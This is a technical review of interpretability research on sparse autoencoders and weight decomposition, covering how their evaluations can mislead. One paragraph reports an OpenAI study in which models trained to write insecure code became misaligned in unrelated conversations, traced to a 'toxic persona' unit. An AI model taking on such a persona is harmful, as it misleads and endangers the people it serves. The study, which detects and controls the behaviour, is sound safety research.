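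Zhang suggests why sparse training has had some success where pruning has given disappointing results. A network trained under a limit on non-zero weights can organise its computation around that limit, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that was learned without one. Testing this would require training the same vision transformer from scratch with sparse weights and extracting its circuits with the same corrections.

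## Sparse autoencoders fitted to finished language models

Researchers fit a sparse autoencoder to activations recorded from one layer of a finished language model. Unlike sparse training and pruning, this leaves the network unchanged and compresses only the description of the layer. Readable units would therefore support the claim that sparse descriptions are easier for people to understand, but they can't show that compression made the model more abstract, because this method doesn't compress the model.

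### Why researchers stopped waiting for clean neurons

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, first tried training language models with very sparse activations, in the extreme case with only one neuron active at a time. That rules out superposition, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

A small example shows why a neuron may respond to more than one situation. Suppose there are four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only in A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82 nats. If the neuron is on in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The neuron that responds to both situations gives better predictions,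 and making activations sparser doesn't prevent this.

Autoencoders minimise squared error instead, which sometimes favours mixtures in this way, as Mencattini and colleagues showed, but not always. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to a language model's design can't make all of its neurons clean. Such changes can still partly succeed, since the later *Sparse Transformer* experiment produced neurons that were much easier to describe than those of a dense model.

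### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to a tiny transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 units on 8 billion sets of activations, and focused on one with 4,096 units. Its units included separate ones for Arabic script, Hebrew and DNA sequences.

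The researchers used human and automated ratings to compare the units with the original neurons. They concluded that the typical unit was interpretable and that units were less mixed than neurons. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), a thesis that includes this work, also describes tests that don't depend on ratings. Holding the Arabic unit at a high value made the model write Arabic. Units from two separately trained transformers also matched each other far better than neurons did.

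In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would work on a large model by applying it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units on a layer halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 units were active per token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance. Many units were dead, including 65% of those in the largest autoencoder.

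Templeton and colleagues found a unit that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. To check this unit and three others, they took about 1,000 pieces of text that activated each unit and asked a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well the text fitted the unit's description. When a unit was strongly active, the text nearly always fitted. They had chosen these four units because they looked simple, so the result doesn't show how easy a typical unit is to interpret. The test also checks only whether the concept is present when the unit is active, not whether the unit is active whenever the concept is present.

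The most interesting result about abstraction is that many units responded to the same concept in several languages and in pictures, even though the autoencoders were trained only on text. A unit can respond to a picture of the bridge only if Claude's layer represents the picture and the words in partly the same direction. This transfer from words to pictures resembles the transfer from red shapes to blue ones that the abstraction score measures. But it is evidence about Claude, which learned those shared directions without a sparse autoencoder.

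Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained sparse autoencoders with up to 16 million units on GPT-4. They also compared units with the raw channels of the residual stream. Across 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language, the best single unit predicted the answers better than the best single channel. Units also had more specific effects, whether or not a person could name them. When one unit in GPT-2 was switched off, the effect on the model's predictions was spread over the equivalent of 10–14% of the possible tokens, compared with 60% for a channel.

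Gao and colleagues also measured how much the reconstruction leaves out. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the 16-million-unit autoencoder's reconstruction, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% as much computation. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on a more common measure, but almost any reconstruction scores well on that measure because it compares the damage with that from setting the whole layer to zero.

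### How a language model rates a unit

Nobody can read 16 million units, so researchers let language models do most of the rating. The version that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used works as follows:

1. Choose a unit at random, leaving out dead ones, and collect up to 15 texts that activate it most strongly.
2. Show them to a language model and ask for a short description of what they have in common, such as "math expressions".
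3. Assemble a test set of 100 texts, 50 that activate the unit at various strengths and 50 random ones that don't.
4. Give the description to a separate copy of the language model, and ask it which of the 100 texts activate the unit.
5. Record the fraction of correct answers. Guessing scores 0.5.

They repeated this for 200 units and averaged the scores. The forum post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* used an earlier procedure from OpenAI and found that sparse coding did better than other ways of choosing directions.

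A unit can score well with a description that is much too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". In earlier work, the description "the word *stop*" had received a high score for this feature. Suppose 2% of texts contain "stop" but only 0.2% contain one of the two phrases. The rater gets all 50 activating texts right, because they all contain "stop", and about 49 of the 50 random texts right, because only about one contains it. The score is 0.99, yet the description is wrong for nine out of ten texts that contain the word. The problem gets worse as autoencoders grow, because their units become more specific.

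Gao and colleagues measured this kind of error with little compute by using a program that writes token patterns instead of English explanations. The program finds the shortest stretch of text that still activates a unit to at least half its original strength, then replaces tokens one by one to see which ones affect the activation. A pattern for the feature above would require "don't" or "can't" before "stop".

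They then ran GPT-2 with every unit's activation predicted from its pattern. At best, the model predicted text better than one that looks only at the current token. The patterns therefore explain something, but they lose most of what the autoencoder had captured. Patterns like these can't express abstract concepts, so the test probably underestimates the units that people would find most interesting.

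### Width, sparsity and absorbed concepts

Greenspan and colleagues give another example of feature splitting, in which a "scientist" unit divides in a wider autoencoder into units for Albert Einstein, Alan Turing and Maria Goeppert Mayer. Someone checking whether the model is representing science in general may prefer the narrower autoencoder.

In Gao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, wider autoencoders generally did better on every measure. Allowing more active units made token patterns worse at explaining the units, but it improved results on the classification tests and made each unit's effect on the output more specific. These trends did not hold at 512 active units, close to the layer's 768 dimensions. No single level of sparsity was therefore best on all of the study's measures of interpretability.

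Splitting is harmless if the general unit stays accurate, but often it fails to activate on some inputs it should detect because a more specific unit activates instead. Researchers call this feature absorption, and Korznikov and colleagues list it among the known faults of sparse autoencoders.

Suppose a layer represents "scientist" with a direction *s* and "Einstein" with a perpendicular direction *e*, both of length 1. A text about some other scientist produces the activations *s*, and a text about Einstein produces *s* + *e*. An autoencoder could have a unit for each direction. Alternatively, its Einstein unit could add both directions at once, (*s* + *e*)/√2. The scientist unit would then have to stay off for Einstein. The encoder can keep it off by taking the dot product of the activations with *s* − *e* instead of *s*, which gives 1 − 1 = 0 for a text about Einstein.

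| | Separate units | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist unit, text about another scientist | 1 | 1 |
| Scientist unit, text about Einstein | 1 | 0 |
| Einstein unit, text about Einstein | 1 | 1.41 |
| L1 penalty, text about Einstein | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both autoencoders reproduce the layer perfectly, but the one with absorption has the lower penalty and one fewer active unit. Training for sparsity therefore favours a scientist unit that stays inactive on some text about scientists. The layer represented "scientist" by the same direction in both kinds of text, which is the kind of abstraction that the abstraction score measures, but the autoencoder with absorption made the layer look less abstract than it was.

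This gap would barely lower the unit's automated score. If 10% of texts are about scientists and 1% are about Einstein, the description "scientists" fits all 50 activating texts and is wrong for an average of about 0.5 of the 50 random ones, so the score is above 0.99. But someone who used the unit to find texts about scientists would miss the one in ten that are about Einstein. The same gap would be more serious in a unit for deception or malicious code.

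Absorption also shortens the message, from 0.550 to 0.517 bits per text, if the sender reports each unit separately, so counting bits doesn't solve the problem either. A hierarchical code, like the earlier one for animals and birds, needs 0.516 bits and has no hole, but an ordinary sparse autoencoder can't use it. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested groups of units, are a partial remedy. The smallest group has to reconstruct the layer on its own, so a specific unit outside the group can't fill the holes in a general unit inside it.

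### Features that drop out when the wording changes

A unit for a concept should stay active when someone expresses the same idea in other words. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this for top-k autoencoders by feeding GPT-2 texts and their paraphrases, and measuring how often a unit that was active on the original was also active on the paraphrase.

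The autoencoder's width and *k* were varied separately. The table shows the average for rare units, those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs.

| Active units allowed (*k*) | Rare units that stayed active | Width | Rare units that stayed active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 3,072 | 57.5% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 6,144 | 58.9% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 12,288 | 57.0% |

Width made almost no difference, but raising *k* made rare units less reliable while improving the reconstructions. Choosing *k* by reconstruction error would therefore produce the least reliable rare units.

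The cause seems to be that scores near the cut-off are very close together. With *k* = 2 and scores of 5, 3.01 and 3.00, a tiny change in the text is enough to swap the last two units. In the widest autoencoder with *k* = 128, the scores on either side of the cut-off differed by less than 0.01 for 54% of inputs. When the text was paraphrased, the active units closest to the cut-off became inactive 94.1% of the time, and those furthest above it 0.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues then added a training term to keep a unit ranked above those with slightly lower scores when the wording changes. On new texts, this kept rare units active 8.83 percentage points more often, with little effect on reconstruction.

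Part of the decline is to be expected. A larger *k* lets in weak activations that a smaller *k* would have left out, and these are the most fragile. Some rare units may also represent a particular word, and those should switch off when the word changes. The autoencoders trained on at most 10 million tokens, far fewer than the large ones above, but longer training alone is unlikely to help. For the smallest autoencoder, the share of rare units that stayed active fell from 80% after 200,000 tokens to 65% after 10 million.

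Fixing the number of active units also does not determine which information the autoencoder loses. Two reconstructions of a layer can be equally sparse and have the same error, even though one loses some detail about colour and the other about shape. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that this can happen and adds a term to the training loss to preserve information that a linear classifier could read from the layer. On GPT-2, the new term reduced the damage to such classifiers by about 11% without worsening reconstruction, so the ordinary autoencoder had discarded readable information that it had room to keep. But in a test on another model, Pythia, the term did not make concepts any easier to read from a few units, which suggests that keeping information in the reconstruction does not necessarily give it a unit of its own.

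### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good scores mean that an autoencoder has found the right features. They began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation was a sum of about 20 features, drawn from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The autoencoders had the correct number of units and the correct sparsity.

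When all features were equally common, a top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they captured about 67% of the variance. One of them, BatchTopK, keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more units than others. It found 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, top-k recovered 43% and the other designs 7–9%. They found almost only the most common features. The features were independent, so correlations between concepts can't explain the failure.

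For real activations, where the right features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with a handicap on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and compared them with normal ones. All had 73,728 units. They used three kinds of handicap:

- In the Frozen Decoder, the direction that each unit adds to the reconstruction stays at its random starting value. The encoder still learns when to activate each unit, and how strongly.
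- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more. The encoder again learns freely.
- In the Frozen Encoder, the direction that each unit reads from the layer stays random. Training adjusts only the threshold for activating the unit and the direction that the unit adds.

The evaluation used two standard tests besides automated rating. Sparse probing finds the unit that best separates texts with some property, such as a profession or a programming language, from texts without it. A classifier then tries to detect the property from that unit alone, and guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing replaces some of the unit activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language as French. The score averages how often the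 intended answer changes and how often the other answers stay the same.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK with about 160 active units.

| Autoencoder | Variance captured | Probing, one unit | Probing, five units | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

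In the abstract, Korznikov and colleagues report that the handicapped autoencoders matched normal ones in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Each handicapped score is from the handicapped autoencoder that did best on that test. The probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder and the editing score from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and neither matched the normal autoencoder on both tests. The Soft-Frozen Decoder also did well in automated rating, scoring 0.88 according to the results section.

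The editing scores should be measured from about 0.5, because an edit that changes nothing never changes the intended fact and always preserves the others. One failed autoencoder for another model, Llama-3-8B, captured none of the variance and still scored 0.485. Measured from 0.5, the Frozen Decoder's 0.55 is a small effect, and only the Soft-Frozen Decoder really matches the normal autoencoder. A tie in the other two layers tested means very little, because even normal autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there.

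### How random the random parts are

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is less random than its name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows each direction to combine 0.8 of its random starting direction with 0.6 of any perpendicular direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a learned overlap of 0.6 with some feature is about 29 times the overlap expected by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe the adjustments as "vanishingly small", but the variance captured is evidence against that description. With the same kind of random start, the autoencoder captured 0.43 of the variance when the directions couldn't move and 0.79 when they could move this far, which closes more than four-fifths of the gap to the normal autoencoder.

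With a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a learned part of 0.31, the editing score fell to 0.68 and the one-unit probing score to 0.64. Both remain fairly close to the normal scores, so the tests seem insensitive to how well the directions fit.

The Frozen Decoder's directions stay fixed throughout training, although the version in the table draws them from a distribution that matches the spread of Gemma's activations. Probing and automated rating depend only on when a unit is active, and the encoder, which determines this, is still trained. A good score therefore shows that useful detectors can develop even when their decoder directions are arbitrary.

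The Frozen Encoder is the hardest control for these two tests because its units detect random patterns. It did clearly worse than the normal autoencoder, which averaged 0.90 in automated rating, while only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's units scored above 0.7. That share is still high for random patterns, but Gemma places texts with similar content near each other, so the most extreme texts along a random direction may well have something in common. With tens of thousands of units to choose from, a probing test will also find some that match a given property by chance.

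Across three layers, two designs and different ways of choosing the random values, normal autoencoders scored higher than random ones by a statistically significant margin in 21 of 30 one-unit probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Training therefore usually helped, but most of a good score can come from sources other than well-fitted features, so a good score alone is weak evidence that the features are well fitted. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders rather than a verdict on the method.

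### Readable units from an untrained model

Another control randomises the language model instead. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted autoencoders to transformers with random weights. The units scored about as high on automated ratings of interpretability as those from trained transformers, across layers and model sizes. Other measures of quality were also broadly similar.

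The units of an untrained transformer can't represent learned concepts, but they can still represent the text. Even with random weights, the word "the" tends to produce similar activations wherever it occurs, and a unit that is active on "the" is very easy to describe. Automated rating gives such a unit the highest score because it favors simple descriptions, and a single word is often simpler to describe than an abstract concept.

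We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether a model uses abstractions. But trained and untrained models may still have different features. It would be surprising if an untrained model had a unit like the one Templeton and colleagues found in Claude, which responded to both insecure code and discussions of it. Testing features across languages, or across text and pictures, would distinguish trained from untrained models better than an average rating does.

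Units can be rated as highly interpretable without each corresponding to a direction in the layer. Abraham (2025), in *deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too*, put extra dense layers before and after the sparse one, so the units depend non-linearly on the activations and the reconstruction is no longer a sum of one direction per unit. The features were still interpretable, though one might expect the extra layers to jumble them up again if sparse autoencoders work only because they undo superposition.

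On GPT-2, autoencoders with one or two extra layers on each side produced units that were rated at least as highly as those from an ordinary autoencoder. Each autoencoder had 24,576 units, with 128 active at a time. The deeper ones had more dead units, which could have affected the ratings, so Abraham doesn't claim that they are better. He acknowledges that the extra layers obscure how a unit relates to the rest of the model. Such units also fail Ayonrinde and colleagues' requirement that each unit make sense separately. The experiment suggests that sparsity accounts for much of a unit's rating, whether or not the unit matches anything the model uses.

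### How far to trust the benchmarks

Many comparisons between sparse autoencoders rely on SAEBench, a standard collection of tests that includes automated rating, sparse probing and causal editing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked these tests by running each one five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. He then calculated how far apart two single scores must be before chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

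| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one unit, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated rating | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one unit, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |

Chanin used the same layer of Gemma-2-2B as Korznikov and colleagues. Their gap in one-unit probing, 0.72 against 0.69, is smaller than the 0.035 needed to detect a difference between single runs. They averaged three runs, which lowers the threshold, but the gap is still close to the smallest the test can detect. The gap in automated rating, 0.90 against 0.87, is probably real. Handicapped autoencoders may therefore seem to match normal ones partly because some of the tests are noisy.

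Two other tests in the collection had a worse problem. In some standard settings, their scores fell as an autoencoder trained, which would mean that training made it worse. One test checks whether switching off the units most associated with gender removes a bias from a classifier, for example when every doctor in its training data is male. The other switches off the units most important for recognising one category and checks that the classifiers for other categories still work. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

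The remaining tests distinguished very different autoencoders but were unreliable for similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, each from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed. Researchers often compare variants this similar using a single run, so some published improvements may be due to chance.

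The 113-dataset version of probing was the most reliable test, but it measures whether units match concepts people chose in advance. Chanin could not check automated rating or causal editing against a known right answer because his artificial data contained no language.

### Simpler ways to find and change a concept

If sparse autoencoders isolate a model's concepts, they should help people detect those concepts and change the model's behaviour. Simpler methods exist for both tasks. For example, one can find a direction for "angry" by averaging the activations over angry texts and subtracting the average over other texts, the same calculation that produced the arrows in the abstraction score. Projecting new activations onto this direction detects anger. Adding the direction to the activations while the model writes, which researchers call steering, tends to make the text angrier.

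*AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), compared methods for steering language models and detecting concepts in them. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model best, and differences between average activations detected concepts best. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), tested sparse units under conditions that should favour them, such as very few labelled examples, wrong labels, or test data that differ from the training data. Classifiers built on sparse units outperformed ordinary classifiers on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary classifiers brought no consistent gain. In the same year, researchers at Google DeepMind also reported negative results and made work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

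These comparisons are demanding for the autoencoder because the simpler methods receive labelled examples of the concept, while the autoencoder trains without labels and may have no single unit for it. The concept may be split over several units, or its unit may fail to activate in cases that a more specific unit has taken over. Still, a person who already knows which concept to look for, and has examples of it, has little reason to use an autoencoder.

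### Looking for concepts nobody has named

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that the comparisons test the wrong use. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument. An autoencoder produces a list of candidate concepts that a person can search, whereas a classifier needs someone to decide beforehand what to classify.

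In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to study why language models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, sometimes start to behave badly in unrelated conversations. They compared the activity of sparse units before and after such training. One unit that stood out corresponded to a toxic persona. Changing its activity strongly affected the bad behaviour, and the unit also helped predict which models would show it. Training a classifier for toxic personas would have required guessing beforehand that they were involved.

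*Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks and colleagues (2024), describes another use. A classifier learns to identify professions from biographies in which profession and gender always go together, so it may rely on gender. A person reads descriptions of the sparse units that the classifier depends on and switches off the units that concern gender. This can reduce the classifier's reliance on gender without any examples of, say, female professors. One of the two tests that Chanin rejected automates this procedure, but he criticizes its use for ranking autoencoders, not the original result.

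In both cases, sparse units gave people a hypothesis or a choice that they could check against the model's behaviour. An automated rating lacks this check. The check doesn't require the units to be the model's true features, only that enough of them are close to something the model uses. Repeating the search for the toxic persona with a Frozen Decoder would be a good way to find out how close they need to be.

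## Splitting finished weights into parts that are rarely needed

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations that pass through a layer, but not the weights that compute them. Parameter decomposition writes the weights of a trained network as a sum of simple parts, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. The number of parts needed for an input is a fairly direct measure of how many parameters that input requires, which the one-layer proposal tries to keep small during training.

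### Two parts and two kinds of picture

Suppose a layer receives two numbers. The first is 1 if a picture contains something red and 0 otherwise, and the second is the same for blue. The layer's four weights produce the outputs (2, 1) for a picture with only red and (1, 3) for a picture with only blue. We can split the weights into a part R, which keeps the two weights from the red input and sets the others to zero, and a part B, which keeps the two from the blue input. R and B add up to the original weights, and R alone gives the same output as the full layer when the picture has no blue.

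Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It makes three demands:

- The parts must add up to the original weights.
- Each input should need as few parts as possible.
- Each part should be simple, which means that it involves few layers and has low rank.

R and B both have rank one, which means that the output of each depends on its input along only a single direction and always lies along a single direction.

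A trick can satisfy these demands. A picture with both colours produces (3, 4) and needs both R and B. We can add a part P that produces (3, 4) by itself when both colours are present, and a part −P that cancels it. The four parts still add up to the original weights, but the picture seems to need only P. The third unit for "red and square" lowered L0 similarly. In the extreme case, every input would have its own part, and the decomposition would be a lookup table.

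The trick works only if we delete R, B and −P together. Leaving R in place gives (3, 4) + (2, 1) = (5, 5), which is wrong. If the picture really needed only P, keeping R shouldn't matter.

### Deleting parts at random

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, built this test into the training. For each input, small networks predict an importance *g* between 0 and 1 for every part. The program then multiplies the part by

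strength = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays whole, while a part with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength. Training keeps the outputs close to the original network's under these random strengths, and a penalty pushes every importance towards 0.

The earlier method estimated each part's contribution from gradients, kept the *k* largest contributors, and trained those to reproduce the network's output. Gradient estimates are often poor, and the method required guessing *k* in advance. Each part also took up as much memory as the whole network. The stochastic method uses rank-one parts, each confined to one weight matrix, and afterwards groups those that are always active together.

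### Networks whose mechanisms were known

Both teams tested their methods on a small network that passes five rarely active features through two neurons. Its weights can be drawn as five arrows in a plane, one for each feature, and each arrow matters only when its feature is present. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, can find at most two parts in these weights. The attribution-based method found all five, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true arrows, but made them about 11% too short. The stochastic method reached a similarity of 1.000 and got the lengths right to within 1%.

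Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey then inserted a layer that copies its two inputs. Their method had room for 20 parts in that layer and used two. This is encouraging because a method that rewards only sparsity could keep dividing the layer into more and more specialised parts.

A harder network computed 100 functions with only 50 neurons. In the weights leading into the neurons, both methods found 100 parts, one for each function. In the weights leading out, the attribution-based method again found about 100 parts, but the stochastic method found a single part of rank 50 that is needed for every input.

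Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey did not know beforehand which answer was right in this half of the test. They favour the single part because it reproduces the network's computations more cleanly, and they attribute the other result to a bad choice of *k*. That seems plausible, but their own method also split the outgoing weights into roughly 100 pieces when they made its penalty too strong. The reconstruction got worse at the same time, which gives some warning of the problem.

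### A small language model in 9,972 parts

Random deletion can miss rare combinations that do a lot of damage. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary that searches for the most harmful strengths. They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside its token table. The method allowed up to 38,912 rank-one parts. It used 9,972 in total and an average of 205 per token.

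Each part consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on which matrix it belongs to. The 205 parts therefore contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or roughly 1% to 3% of the weights they came from. All 9,972 parts together contain between 15 and 38 million, so the decomposition is a short description of the weights needed for one token, but not necessarily of the whole network.

The short description also loses accuracy. The last column below shows what share of its original training the model had completed when its loss matched that of the short description.

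| Parts in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The adversary did much more damage, changing the predictions by 0.83 nats after 20 search steps and by 40 nats after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would differ from the original predictions by at most 10.8 nats, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts greatly affect the output. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this but don't know how much is enough. They don't want complete robustness, because many unused parts each add a little noise, and an adversary can make it add up by keeping only the noise that points one way.

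Another reason to insist on the deletion tests is that the choice of parts could convey the next token by itself, as with the choice of nodes in Drori's circuits. Going by its stated dimensions, the network that predicts the importances has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Specifying which 205 of the 9,972 parts to use takes about 1,400 bits per token, while specifying the next token takes at most 15.6. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly say that near-perfect reconstruction from the selected parts alone would be trivial if they trained for it, and would prove little.

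Many of the parts are easy to interpret. One in an attention layer is active on the word "it", and another on conjunctions such as "and" and "but". When the model had to close an angle bracket, deleting two parts cut the probability of the right token from 0.547 to 0.046. In another test, a language model had to spot the odd one out among texts that activate a part. It did about as well for parts with importance above 0.1 as for the units of transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a layer's output from its input. The clearest advantage was in attention, where a single pair of parts directed several heads towards recent tokens, and someone studying one head at a time would have seen only a piece of that computation.

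### The parts that one kind of text needs

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, come closest to asking how many parameters a simple part of the data requires. They decompose only the weights that matter for chosen texts and leave everything else in one large remainder. They also train on ordinary text, with the remainder switched on, to keep the parts from interfering there.

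A search for the parts used on CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, found 1,638 in the same four-layer model. That is about a sixth as many as in the full decomposition, and the search took about 7% of the computation. A model built from these parts alone stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, differing by about 0.6 nats, but differed by at least 2 nats on everything else.

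Many of the 1,638 parts are also active in other kinds of text, as one would expect if they are reusable. Others are surprisingly specific, such as one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. This specificity may reflect how the model works, but the training could also favour specific parts over shared ones, because it penalises parts for being needed in ordinary text.

In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey described the four-layer model as the largest to be fully decomposed. They also applied the targeted method to a 12-layer model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 85 million parameters excluding its token tables, but only for two short prompts.

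### Two sparse matrices in place of a dense one

The method can be applied to larger models if it no longer requires that each input need only a few parts. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace a dense weight matrix *W* with the product of two matrices, *A* and *B*, that are mostly zeros. This creates a set of intermediate units, each of which reads from a few inputs through *A* and writes to a few outputs through *B*. They choose the non-zero entries to keep the layer's outputs as close as possible to the originals on a small sample of text.

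They replaced individual matrices in GPT-2, in three Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, and in Qwen3.5-27B. To find a circuit, they ranked the units by their estimated effect on a task, kept the highest-ranked ones and fixed the rest at their averages. At the same loss before pruning, these circuits needed fewer connections than those from transcoders or a modified version of the adversarial method.

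As in the weight-sparse models, some of that saving is automatic. If a matrix with 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs is factored through 768 middle units, using half as many non-zero numbers as the original, each unit has 1,536 connections on average. A dense unit would have 3,840, so a sparse circuit with the same number of units has 2.5 times fewer connections. Yan and colleagues found that two exact but dense factorisations needed more connections than their method, but that comparison has the same bias. Their finding that the sparse circuits also generally needed fewer units is better evidence.

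Errors accumulate when every layer changes. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2, leaving 26.8 million non-zero weights, about 32% of the original number. The loss was 3.90. Adjusting the non-zero values while keeping their positions fixed lowered it to 3.44. They also used Gao and colleagues' method to train a model from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights, and it reached 3.45. The factorised model used less than 1% as much text, not counting the text OpenAI had already used to train GPT-2.

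The same matrix can also be factorised in more than one reasonable way. At 75% sparsity, a version fitted without any text reproduced the weights more accurately than the usual version (relative error 0.366 against 0.415), but the model predicted text better with the usual version. Yan and colleagues warn that the units may also depend on the sample text, the starting point and the number of non-zero entries allowed, so a circuit made of them is not a unique account of what the model does.

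### Helpful connections and noise

The methods so far search for new parts. Another approach is to keep the features that researchers already use and determine which connections between them matter. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to its feed-forward layer, then calculated the strength of all the connections among tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in total.

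The model can't set all 16.8 million direct connections from 4,096 input tokens to 4,096 output tokens independently, because they all pass through a residual stream of only 256 channels. Strengthening one connection therefore changes others. The strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only make predictions worse. When the model is completing the word ACETYLCHOLINE and has reached "IN", other parts of the model outweigh the connection, and "E" is the top prediction.

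Turner and colleagues measured a connection's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when they remove it. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But when they kept just 1% of connections, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, the predictions were much worse.

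In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% were helpful on average and 12.7% did nothing. The 47.6% is less meaningful than it seems, because about 44% would look helpful even if every active connection had a purely random effect. Turner and colleagues got a firmer result by counting only the helpful connections whose effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. These still made up tens of percent of connections, or tens of millions in a model with 2.9 million parameters.

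A more lenient count includes only enough connections to supply 90% of the total helpfulness. This takes an estimated 2.4% of them, or about 8 million, still nearly three times the size of the original model. Supplying 99% takes 13.6%.

This list of connections is therefore a longer description than the weights it came from, even without the noise. Turner and colleagues attribute this to the choice of features. If the model has a rule that fragments in capitals follow other fragments in capitals, describing it token by token takes a separate connection for every pair, whereas using one feature for "capitals" would take very few. The local code for coloured shapes had the same problem. A better set of features might give a short list, but nobody has found one for this model.

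### The model's structure or the objective's preference

The best evidence that parameter decomposition finds something in the model comes from changing the number of parts available. Bushnaq and colleagues varied this number from half to four times the original, and the method always used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts, by a stricter count than the one that gave 9,972. Transcoders used nearly all their units, however many they had.

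Many parts come out differently when the random seed changes, though the total number of parts stays nearly the same. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that parts matched across different full decompositions of the same model had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for the directions they write to and 0.51 for the directions they read from. This agreement is better than chance, since the best match among 1,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would score only about 0.12.

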